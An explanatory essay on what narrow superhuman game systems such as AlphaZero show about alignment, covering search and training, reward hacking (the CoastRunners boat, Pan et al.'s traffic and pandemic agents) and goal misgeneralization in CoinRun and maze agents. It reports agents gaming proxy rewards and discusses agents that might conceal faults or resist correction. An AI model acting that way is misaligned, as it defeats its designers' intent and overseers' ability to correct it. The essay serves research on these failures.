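# What Narrow Superhuman AI Systems Can and Cannot Show About Alignment

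## What a narrow superhuman system is, and what it lacks

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that pursue what their designers intend, and how to notice and correct those that do not. Most of its literature concerns general agents, which act across many domains and have broad knowledge of the world, including people and how they train AI. A smaller body of work studies narrow systems, whose inputs, outputs and training all stay inside one domain, such as the legal moves on a Go board. Some narrow systems are superhuman, meaning they are stronger than the best human players in ordinary play, but they contain no representation of their overseers, the people or systems that train, test, correct or switch off an AI system.

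IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 with an evaluation function that grandmasters and programmers had tuned by hand. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo, which had learned partly from records of human games, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international Go titles. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues then extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), calling the program AlphaZero. They gave it only the rules of each game and trained a separate copy for each. The training method is therefore fairly general, but each network it produces is narrow, since the chess copy cannot play Go.

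### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network computes

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

where s is the position on the board, θ stands for the network's adjustable parameters, p is a list of probabilities, one for each possible move, and v is a single number between −1 and 1 that predicts the result of the game. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, describe the chess network as a trunk of twenty layers that ends in two branches, a policy head for p and a value head for v. Its input is a stack of 119 grids of eight squares by eight. The grids mark where each kind of piece stands now and stood over the previous seven positions, whose turn it is, which castling moves remain legal, and a few counters. That is everything the network receives.

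The search, called Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), explores possible continuations before the program moves. It runs many simulations, each of which starts at the current position and walks forward through imagined moves. At every position along the way, the simulation takes the move a with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(total visits) / (1 + N(s,a))

N(s,a) is the number of earlier simulations that took move a from position s, and the total visits are the sum of those counts over all moves from s. P(s,a) is the probability the network gave the move when it first evaluated s. Q(s,a) is the average of the network's values v for the positions reached through that move. The constant c sets how much the search explores. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the AlphaGo Zero paper by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes what happens when a simulation reaches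 an unevaluated position. The network evaluates the position, and the search stores the new move probabilities there. The search then goes back along the path, adding one to each visit count and including the new value v in each average Q.

Suppose a position has three legal moves, A, B and C, to which the network gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. Suppose also that c is 1 and that 100 simulations have passed through the position. A has 60 visits and an average value of 0.10, B has 5 visits and an average of 0.20, and C has 35 visits and an average of 0.05. The formula gives A a score of 0.10 + 0.6 × 10/61, or about 0.20. B gets 0.20 + 0.1 × 10/6, or about 0.37, and C gets about 0.13. The next simulation goes to B, even though the network gave it the lowest probability, because its few visits so far have turned out well. If the network values the newly reached position at 0.50, B's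 average rises to 0.25. Each visit also shrinks B's exploration bonus, so B keeps receiving simulations only if its average stays high.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues published the *Science* version of their AlphaZero work, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, in December 2018. The paper shows the program's search at move 30 of a game against Stockfish, then the champion chess engine, after a hundred simulations, a thousand, and so on up to a million. The search considered pushing a pawn to c6, and the program eventually played a different pawn to d5.

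### How the network learns

The network begins with random parameters and plays against itself, a procedure called self-play. In the invented position, training would run 800 simulations. Say these end with 240 visits to A, 480 to B and 80 to C. Dividing by 800 turns the counts into a new list of probabilities, π = (0.3, 0.6, 0.1). The program draws its move from that list, most likely B, and the game goes on to its end, where the rules settle the outcome z: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, counted from the side of the player who was to move. Training then adjusts θ to reduce the loss

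l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c|θ|²

The first term penalises a wrong prediction of the result. If the network had put v at 0.1 and the player won, the term contributes (1 − 0.1)², or 0.81. The middle term penalises move probabilities that differ from those of the search. With p = (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) it is about 1.66, and its minimum, reached when p equals π, is about 0.90. The last term, in which c is a different constant from the one in the search, discourages large parameters so that the network does not merely memorise its games.

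So the network learns to guess immediately what the search would have concluded after 800 simulations, and the next round of search starts from the better guess. The loop uses no human judgement of which moves are good. For chess, Silver and colleagues ran it for nine hours and 44 million games, using 5,000 of Google's specialised processors to generate the games. In the 2018 match against Stockfish, the program won 155 of 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew the rest, while examining about 60,000 positions a second compared with Stockfish's 60 million.

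### What a rating gap means

Players and programmers measure strength on the Elo scale, after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo. Only differences between ratings carry meaning. If one player stands d points above another, the formula for the stronger player's expected score per game, with a draw counted as half a point, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Equal players expect 0.5 each, and a lead of 200 points gives about 0.76. For a lead of 800 the exponent is −2, so the expected score is 1/(1 + 0.01), or 0.99: ninety-nine points from a hundred games. That is roughly the distance between engines and people in chess. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)*, a post on an online forum, sets Stockfish's rating of about 3700 against the human record of 2882, which Magnus Carlsen holds, and adds that Carlsen's one expected point in a hundred games would almost certainly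 consist of two draws. (The AlphaGo Zero paper prints the formula with e in place of 10. Its own remark that 200 points means a 75% chance of winning fits only the version with 10.)

Large rating gaps need careful interpretation, because a rating describes results within one pool of players, and engines and grandmasters seldom meet in rated games. Ratings also can't measure how far ahead a player is if he wins every game. The regulations of FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, call the rating difference for a perfect score indeterminate and enter it in the table "notionally as 800". Finally, a rating averages over the positions that come up in ordinary play, so a superhuman rating does not imply superhuman judgement in every position.

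The scale does make it possible to separate the network's strength from the contribution of search. Silver and colleagues entered AlphaGo Zero's network in a tournament without search, so that it played whichever move it gave the highest probability. It rated 3,055, a little below the 3,144 of the early AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion Fan Hui in 2015. With search, the same network rated 5,185. By the rating formula, the network alone would score about five points in a million games against the full program, which nobody could check by playing. Still, the ratings indicate that the network alone was roughly as strong as a program that beat a professional, and that most of the margin over humans came from looking ahead.

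### Skill, planning and strategic awareness

Skill of this kind is easy to confuse with planning and awareness of one's own situation. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith separates them in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He considers an AI system worth worrying about as a possible seeker of power over people only if it has advanced capabilities, planning and strategic awareness together.

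Skill in a domain is the simplest property to judge. AlphaZero has it at three games, with a separate copy for each. The best poker programs have it too. Pluribus, for example, beat professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2019. A present-day language-model agent is a network trained on text that is given tools such as a web browser or a command line and run in a loop until it finishes a task. Its skill is uneven across an enormous range of tasks. Carlsmith counts a system as having advanced capabilities if it beats the best humans at work that confers real power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking and persuasion. AlphaZero's margin over Carlsen at chess does not meet that standard.

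Planning, in Carlsmith's sense, means making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives on the basis of a model of the world. A system qualifies, whatever its internal machinery, if treating it as a planner predicts its behavior about as well as it does for a person arranging a trip. A thermostat does not meet this standard. AlphaZero, one of his examples, does, because it uses the rules of the game as its model of the world, compares future positions, and picks moves by their expected result. A poker program that searches ahead during a hand also qualifies, although its model must also cover cards it cannot see and the hands its opponents might hold. Carlsmith left open whether text predictors like GPT-3, the 2020 language model, plan in this sense. He pointed out that writing a business plan on request is not enough, since the system would have to use the plan to choose its own actions.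 Agents that break a task into steps, run them, and revise the list when a step fails come much closer to doing that.

An agent has strategic awareness if the models it plans with are broad and accurate enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the real environment. As a rough test, Carlsmith asks whether the system could answer certain questions about as well as a human could, such as what would happen if it had more computing power or if it tried to stop humans from turning it off. AlphaGo fails, he writes, because its models cover only the Go board. AlphaZero fails for the same reason, however many moves ahead it searches. Pluribus also fails, because its model of other players covers only their cards and bets.

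Language-model agents are the difficult case. They have read about data centres, software updates and the companies that build them, and they can answer both of Carlsmith's questions at length. But his condition also requires an agent to use this knowledge in forming its plans. How far an agent does so has to be tested by experiment, and the answer may vary by model and task. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) describes a narrower precondition, situational awareness, which means that a system knows it is an AI system and knows whether it is currently in training or in deployment. The question hardly arises for AlphaZero, because none of its 119 input grids distinguishes a training game from a championship match.

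### Why a system that cannot evade its overseers is worth studying

Carlsmith illustrates what strategic awareness adds by comparing AI with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't try to avoid being cleaned up. A capable agent with bad objectives and a good model of its overseers might behave well under test, conceal a fault or resist correction, so its good behaviour in the laboratory would be poor evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. Learning about alignment from such a system by trial and error is dangerous because some errors may be irreversible. A system too weak to evade anyone is safe to experiment on, but the experiments may reveal too little, since the failures people fear come from systems more capable than they are.

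Narrow superhuman systems partly avoid this problem because they exceed every human in skill but cannot use that skill against the people studying them. Their inputs and outputs prevent it, regardless of whether they have goals, which is disputed for game engines. AlphaGo Zero's network can output only 362 actions, placing a stone on one of the 361 points or passing, and none of these can stop researchers from turning it off. Researchers can show it the same position a thousand times, retrain it, alter its internal numbers or train an opponent to exploit it, all without giving it a chance to hide anything.

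Narrowness alone would not guarantee this. A program that only found and exploited security holes would also be narrow, yet its outputs would act on other people's computers, and hacking is on Carlsmith's list of powerful tasks. A board game is safe because it is closed, meaning that its moves have consequences only on the board.

Game programs' lack of strategic awareness also limits the evidence they provide. Strategic awareness makes general agents hard to study, so a finding about game programs may or may not carry over to them. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, confidently treats chess programs as a preview of superintelligence in general, but each finding needs its own argument for why it carries over.

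Many of the experiments in this literature use agents that are not superhuman. These are small networks that learn to run through a simple video game, find their way through a maze or push boxes onto marked squares, and a person could usually do as well or better. Researchers use them because they take little enough computing power to train repeatedly with one condition changed, which few groups could do with a system that needs 5,000 processors to generate its games. The experimenter can also design the levels so that two possible goals, such as reaching a coin and reaching the right-hand edge of the screen, coincide throughout training and differ only in the test. Such agents lack strategic awareness, as AlphaZero does, so they are equally safe to experiment on. They cannot provide evidence about what happens when a system is stronger than the people checking it.

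## When the score is not what the designers wanted

AlphaZero learns from the results of its games, which the rules of chess determine. Most tasks have no such score, so the designers have to write one. AlphaZero is trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the system's policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, so that actions followed by a high total reward become more likely. The designers' wishes affect this training only through the reward.

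The proxy reward is the reward used in training, and the true reward is the one that would capture what the designers wanted. Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the two. Reward hacking happens when a system increases the proxy reward at the expense of the true reward.

### A boat that never finished the race

The best-known example is a boat in the video game CoastRunners. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes what happened when OpenAI included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games. Most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect good racing. Instead, the trained agent found an isolated lagoon, where it circled and repeatedly knocked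 over the same three targets, timing each pass to when they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Its score was still about 20% higher than human players achieved on average, and higher than a boat could get by completing the course normally.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how circling can score more than racing. Suppose a race lasts at most 100 seconds, the course has 20 targets worth 100 points each, and crossing the finish line earns another 500. A boat that hits every target and finishes scores 2,500 points. Another boat hits two targets, reaches the lagoon after 10 seconds and circles there until time runs out. Each circle takes 10 seconds and hits three targets, so the boat completes nine circles and scores 200 + 2,700 = 2,900. Even if it catches fire and loses one circle, it scores 2,600. Raising the finishing bonus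 to 1,000 would make racing the better choice, but only because the race ends at 100 seconds. If it lasted 200 seconds, the circling boat would score 5,900.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) treats the boat's points as a case of reward shaping, which means giving rewards along the way to make a distant goal easier to learn. Shaping can change which policy is best unless the rewards are "potential-based". Roughly, each reward must equal the change in some quantity that depends on the boat's situation, such as its distance along the course. A boat that circles back to where it started then earns nothing overall, because it loses whatever it gained.

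OpenAI suggested other remedies at the time, including imitating human players, occasional human feedback, and training on many similar games so that the agent learns that races are meant to be finished. Clark and Amodei warned that the last of these could also go wrong, because an agent trained on games where driving off the road carries only a small penalty might treat it as equally minor in a setting where it matters a great deal.

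### Stronger agents, worse results

One boat can't show whether the problem grows as agents improve. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this in four simulated environments:

- In the traffic task, the agent controls the acceleration of a few autonomous cars among simulated human drivers.
- In the pandemic task, it raises, lowers or keeps the level of social restrictions each day in a population modelled on Austin, Texas. It receives test results but not the true number of infections.
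- In the Atari game Riverraid, it flies a plane over a river and shoots at enemies.
- In the glucose task, it decides every five minutes how much insulin to give a simulated patient with Type 1 diabetes.

Pan and colleagues wrote nine proxies for these tasks. They trained agents on each proxy and then measured the true reward.

| Environment | True reward | Proxy | True reward fell? | Sudden shift? |
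|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Short commutes, little acceleration | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Same | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Same | Average speed in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Same | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Health, economic and political costs | Gives health too little weight | No | No |
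| Pandemic | Same | Leaves out political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Points, with smooth movement | Gives smoothness too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Game score | Survival with as little shooting as possible | No | No |
| Glucose | Expected cost of treatment | Health risk only | Yes | No |

They varied the agents' capability in four ways. Mostly they changed network size, by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand depending on the environment. As the networks grew, the proxy reward tended to rise, and the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. They tested each of the other three variations in a single environment. In Riverraid, longer training on the proxy that underweights smoothness first raised the true reward and then lowered it, although the table lists that proxy as harmless. In traffic, finer control over acceleration left the proxy reward about the same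 and lowered the true reward. In the pandemic task, more testing, which gave the agent better information, also left the proxy reward about the same and lowered the true reward slightly. The evidence that proxy reward rises while true reward falls therefore comes mainly from varying network size and training time.

In four of the five failures, the true reward dropped abruptly at a certain network size because the agent switched to a different strategy. Pan and colleagues call these drops phase transitions. In one traffic task, cars from an on-ramp try to join a highway, and the proxy is the average speed of all vehicles. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp. As an invented example, suppose 20 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If the ramp car merges, all 21 travel at 27 metres per second. If it stops,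 the other 20 travel at 30, and the average is 600/21, or about 28.6. Stopping gives a higher average speed, even though the ramp car never joins the highway.

The other failures are more open to dispute. In the pandemic task, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier and so kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. This counts as a failure only because restricting people before infections are visible is politically damaging. In the glucose task, larger networks lowered the patient's health risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, and found the larger network's treatment more expensive. At those prices, it must have used over 4,200 extra units for every visit it prevented. It is odd to treat cost as the true reward and health as the proxy, and later researchers reversed the two.

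Measuring the correlation between the proxy and the true reward would have given little warning. It was positive in most cases, even for the fully trained agents, and negative only in the on-ramp task with average speed as the proxy.

Pan and colleagues therefore tried to detect bad policies without using the true reward. They gave each detector a trusted policy, from a small or medium-sized network, and a set of other policies that one of them had labelled acceptable or problematic. The detector ran an unknown policy, compared its action probabilities with those of the trusted policy in the same situations, and turned the differences into an anomaly score. They measured success as the chance that a random problematic policy would score higher than a random acceptable one, which is 50% for guessing. On the pandemic task, a detector that used the average difference got 45.2%, while one that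 used the spread of the differences got 88.1%. But the second detector got only 57.1% on one of the four traffic tasks, and every detector they reported fell below 60% on at least one task. The samples were also small. The pandemic task had six problematic and seven acceptable policies, so 88.1% means the detector ranked 37 of 42 pairs correctly.

### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked what a proxy would have to be like for hacking to be impossible, whatever path training takes. They write J₁(π) for the total reward that policy π earns on average under the reward function R₁. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

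J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In words, the two rewards disagree about which of the policies is better. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans some selection of three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy reward is 1 for the attic and 0 for the bedroom and kitchen, it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. The owner ranks them the other way, so the proxy is hackable. If the proxy instead gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and 0 for the kitchen, it never ranks one selection above another that the owner prefers, so it is not hackable, even though it ignores a room the owner cares about.

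This second proxy is safe from hacking only if the robot never randomises its choices. Suppose it can randomise, and compare cleaning the attic half the time with always cleaning the kitchen. The proxy gives the first policy 0.5 and the second 0, while the owner gives them 0.5 and 1. The proxy is now hackable, because switching from the second policy to the first raises the proxy's score but lowers the owner's.

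Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general. Over all stochastic policies, which may randomise, two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them is constant or if both rank every policy in the same order. The proof uses the fact that a policy's total reward is a sum,

J(π) = Σ R(s,a) · F(s,a)

where F(s,a) is the number of times, on average, that the policy takes action a in state s, with later times counting for less. Each policy is then a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, and each reward function gives a direction in which the points score higher. The stochastic policies fill a region with volume, so from a point inside it one can take a small step any way the region extends. Unless the two rewards increase in the same direction there, some step goes uphill for one and downhill for the other, and the two ends of that step are a hackable pair. Looking only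 at policies that do well on the proxy does not help, since those also fill a region with volume.

The result changes for a finite set of policies, because they are separate points. One can rotate the direction of the true reward until two policies that it ranked differently become equal, without reversing the order of any pair. Skalse and colleagues concluded that a finite set always allows an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) made a small correction to the theorem, adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. For example, if there are only two policies and the true reward ranks them differently, a proxy can only agree with that ranking, reverse it or be constant.

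The finite case provides little reassurance about neural networks, which usually output probabilities that can vary continuously. But the definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. It counts a proxy as hackable even if the disagreement concerns only policies that training would never reach, such as one where a dishwashing robot solves climate change. Showing that a proxy is hackable therefore establishes that hacking is possible, but not how likely it is.

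### How optimising a proxy first helps and then hurts

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In reinforcement learning, it predicts that optimising a proxy will improve the true reward up to a point and then reduce it. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) measured how often this happens. They generated thousands of small artificial environments, such as grids of at most 14 squares a side, drew true rewards at random, and mixed each with a second random reward to make proxies at various distances from it. They then optimised the proxies with increasing pressure. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. In the rest, it never dropped below an earlier peak.

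Their explanation uses the same space of visit counts. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and optimisation moves through it in the direction that raises the proxy fastest until it hits a face, then continues along that face. An invented example in two dimensions is a balloon in a room whose ceiling slopes upward to the left. The proxy is the balloon's height, and the true reward is its height plus its distance to the right. The balloon first rises two metres, which raises both rewards by two. Then it touches the ceiling and slides along it, moving two metres left for each metre it climbs. With each of those metres climbed, the proxy rises by one and the true reward falls by one.

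The remedy is to stop before the slide. Suppose the designers know that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. Karwowski and colleagues proved that optimisation should stop when

(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin θ · (length of the proxy vector)

In the room, the proxy vector has length 1 and the angle is 45 degrees, so the threshold is about 0.71. While the balloon rises freely, it gains one metre of height per metre moved. Along the ceiling it gains only 1/√5, or about 0.45, metres of height per metre moved. This is below the threshold, so the rule stops the balloon at the ceiling.

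This rule prevented the drop in every experiment, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. It loses this much because it guards against a drop in every true reward within the angle θ, and most of those would have kept rising. The guarantee also fails if the real angle is larger than the designers' estimate of θ.

### What later work added

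These results are now old. The boat example dates from 2016, and the later experiments used small agents. Since then, work on narrow agents has focused on fixes and better definitions.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the true reward in ordinary behaviour. In normal traffic, for example, higher average speed means shorter commutes. They therefore define a proxy relative to a base policy, such as a model of human driving, and require only that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation r over the situations and actions that policy produces. Hacking occurs if optimising the proxy yields less true reward than the base policy does. The correlation requirement is easier to satisfy than unhackability, and the definition of hacking gives a clear threshold for failure.

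The definition leads to a remedy. Training maximises the proxy reward minus a penalty,

λ · √χ², with λ = σ · √(1 − r²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the base policy. The quantity χ² measures how far the new policy's visits to situations and actions depart from those of the base policy. With a correlation of 0.8, the factor √(1 − r²) is 0.6, and with a perfect correlation the penalty vanishes. Human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on a ramp, so a policy that does so pays heavily.

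Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty in three of Pan's environments, among others. In traffic, the base policy had a true reward of −2.28 (in thousands), and training on the proxy alone reduced it to −57.38. Training with the penalty raised it to −1.15, close to the −0.93 of an agent trained on the true reward. The penalty helped much less in the pandemic task, where the agent trained with the best χ² version scored −10.68, against −12.26 for the base policy and −2.65 for training on the true reward. These figures use the best penalty strength for each method, and a designer who could not measure the true reward would have to guess that strength. The penalty also worked well in the glucose task, where Laidlaw and colleagues reversed Pan's arrangement by making health the true reward and cost part of the proxy.

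*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same traffic, pandemic and glucose simulators, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on Laidlaw's definition. Much of this work relies on the same few simulators, so agreement between the papers is weaker evidence than it would be if they had used different ones.

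Similar problems can arise when a system's picture of its environment is wrong. Some agents plan with a world model, a learned prediction of what each action will lead to. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that, over policy sets with volume, an inaccurate model will rank some pair of policies in the wrong order unless it ranks all of them correctly or rates them all equal. Small errors do limited damage over short horizons. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model's predicted probabilities are off by at most δ, no pair is ranked in the wrong order with a gap of more than ε in both the model and the real environment, as long as the agent plans fewer than about √(ε/δ) steps ahead. With δ at 0.01 and ε at 1, that limit is about ten steps.

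### Why board games escape this failure

AlphaZero avoids both kinds of error. Its search uses the exact rules to work out what each move does to the board, and its training score is based on the rules for winning, which is what its designers wanted it to do. Chess has no equivalent of the lagoon, because any way of scoring +1 is a win. Krakovna and colleagues make the same point with AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol, which surprised expert players and proved pivotal. They regard such moves and the boat's circling as products of the same inventiveness, and distinguish them by whether the specification was right. A program meant to teach beginners would be different, since winning would be only a proxy for teaching.

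Chess and Go therefore cannot show how often designers write a bad score, or what a superhuman system would do with one. The agents that do provide evidence were not superhuman at their intended tasks. The CoastRunners agent beat people only at collecting points, and Pan's agents were competent controllers in simulators. The trend with network size suggests that stronger systems would exploit a bad score more effectively, but nobody has tested this at the level of AlphaZero.

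The exemption for board games also covers only the final score. The value head's estimates, which guide AlphaZero's search, can be wrong about a particular position even though the score they were learned from is right. A system trained on a correct score may also fail to learn the intended goal and instead pursue something that merely correlated with the score in training. This failure is called goal misgeneralization.

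## When a correct score still teaches the wrong goal

A training score can separate two behaviours only in situations where they earn different amounts. Suppose a video game rewards the player for touching a coin, and every training level has its coin at the right-hand end. A player that looks for coins and a player that always runs right earn the same reward on these levels, so even a correct score can't favour one over the other. If training produces the player that runs right and somebody then moves the coin, it will still get past the obstacles and enemies but will often miss the coin.

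Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of this failure. They distinguish it from reward misspecification, the boat's problem, where the unwanted behaviour earns a high score. An agent with a misgeneralized goal scores badly in the new situation, even on the reward used to train it. They also distinguish it from incompetence, where the agent does nothing sensible in the new situation and the only risk is an accident.

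*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that failed through incompetence in one test and by pursuing a wrong goal in another. The agent moves through a three-dimensional world full of obstacles and has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes from episode to episode. It gets a reward for visiting the right next sphere and a penalty for visiting a wrong one. In training it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow that partner. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it became incompetent and got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully, kept collecting penalties, and scored far worse than a random policy. Its inputs included its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to change course.

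Langosco and colleagues also offer a formal test. Let τ be the path an agent takes in the new environment. A policy's goal has misgeneralized if its reward there is low and, on average over its paths,

p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

The left side is the probability of the path averaged over many imagined agents, each heading for a different goal. The right side averages it over "devices", which follow fixed rules for responding to what they observe. In a 20-by-20 grid, a path to where the goal used to be was about eight million times more probable under the agents than under the devices. A path that wandered at random until it hit a memorised route had only a 7% probability of coming from an agent. But the researchers wrote the rules that generated these paths, and the calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments.

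Shah and colleagues use a looser definition that covers any learning system, but they also require the system to be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little tuning would make it do the task well. Neither definition requires the network to represent a goal, and whether "goal" is the right word for such behaviour is a separate dispute.

### The coin at the end of the level

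The coin game is CoinRun, part of Procgen, a suite of simple video games that generate new levels automatically. The agent starts on the left and earns 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. Langosco and colleagues trained it for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, always with the coin against a wall at the right end. When they then put the coin in random reachable places, the agent generally ignored it and went on to the end of the level.

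An agent trying to run right and one trying to reach the wall would behave the same way in this test, so the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went through it every time. Like AlphaZero, the agent has one output that chooses actions and another that predicts future reward. The predicted reward was highest just before the wall, so the two outputs had learned different proxies. In a comparison of 950 images, the predicted reward was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference.

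The failure became much rarer once 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, and rarer still as that share grew. Shah and colleagues replicated the failure and found a similar fix. An agent trained with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of the level later collected coins placed anywhere.

How often the agent gets the coin is a poor measure of what it has learned, because many randomly placed coins lie on the way to the end of the level. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) compared a standard agent with a blind policy that cycled at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right. Over 50,000 levels with random coins, the trained agent collected the coin in 59.13% and the blind policy in 55.50%. The agent's skill at avoiding monsters and pits could explain the 3.6-point gap, so its score isn't strong evidence that it had half learned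 to want coins.

Other checks also suggest that the coin had little or no influence on the agents. When Shah and colleagues made it invisible, their agent's reward barely changed. Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy that could not see it would have. This baseline supports the diagnosis, but it also shows that a raw success rate can hide the failure.

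Armstrong and colleagues, some of whom work at Aligned AI, then proposed a remedy. Their proprietary method used 50 of the changed levels, without any reward information, to produce two candidates for the true reward, and a human chose between them. The resulting agent collected 71.70% of the coins. They did not compare it with an agent trained on randomly placed coins from the start, so it is hard to say how much of the problem remained.

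### Corners, colours and keys

Langosco and colleagues repeated the design in a maze where a mouse is rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese. The cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, so the mouse learned to go to that corner and ignored cheese placed elsewhere. Varying the cheese's position within a larger region around the corner helped, but the mouse kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

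A variant of the experiment tested color against shape instead of location. The mouse learned to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random, and then faced a maze with a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where the red line blocked the way. The training reward fits both "line" and "yellow", and the designers may have meant either, so this case is closer to an ambiguous instruction than to a mistake.

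In the keys-and-chests game, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so nearly every key was worth fetching. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests. With eight keys and four chests, for example, an efficient agent would collect four keys and open the chests. The trained agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, which delayed its reward. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only show how many it is carrying. The proxy, collecting keys, was a useful step towards the reward and came more often than the reward itself, which may be why the agent learned it.

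### Inside a maze network

Behaviour alone cannot show whether the mouse fails to detect distant cheese or detects it and goes elsewhere. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked inside one of these networks, which had been trained with the cheese always in the top-right 5×5 squares. They ran it on 5,239 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and to the top-right corner split at some square, forcing a choice. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so it pursued at least two things, the cheese and the corner.

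Which one it pursued was partly predictable. A simple regression on three distances predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time, against 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The mouse was more likely to go for the cheese when it was close in a straight line, even after the researchers controlled for the length of the walk, which is the only distance that would matter to an efficient mouse.

About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly preserves the layout of the maze, for 32,768 activations in all. Mini and colleagues inspected them and found 11 channels (7, 8, 42, 44, 55, 77, 82, 88, 89, 99 and 113) whose high values moved when the cheese moved.

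To test whether the mouse's choices depended on these channels, the researchers replaced the channels' activations with those from a different maze, a form of activation patching. The mouse's preferred move at the deciding square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese somewhere else, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. So the channels carry mostly, but not only, the cheese's location. The result was weaker over whole mazes. Same-place swaps changed the action probabilities by 0.88% on average and random swaps by 1.26%, while the same swaps on eleven other channels chosen at random changed them by 0.60% and 0.54%, respectively.

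The researchers then redirected the mouse without retraining it. They set one activation in channel 55 to +5.5, at the grid position matching a square of the maze, and the mouse often walked towards that square and ignored the real cheese. They measured success by the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct step along the direct path. If three steps have probabilities 0.9, 0.4 and 0.6, their product is 0.216 and the geometric mean is the cube root of that, 0.6. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, editing channel 55 gave an average of 0.647, and editing all 11 channels gave 0.695. Even with a probability of 0.695 at every step, the mouse would have less than a 3% chance of walking a ten-step path without deviating. Moving the actual cheese worked better than any edit, so other parts of the network must track it too.

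Channel 55 could be a record of where the cheese is or part of the mouse's desire for it. One of the study's experiments favours the first reading. Mini and colleagues took the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in the maze, then subtracted it from the network's activations as it ran. The mouse then usually behaved as if the cheese were hidden. Adding the same difference did not change how strongly the mouse sought cheese.

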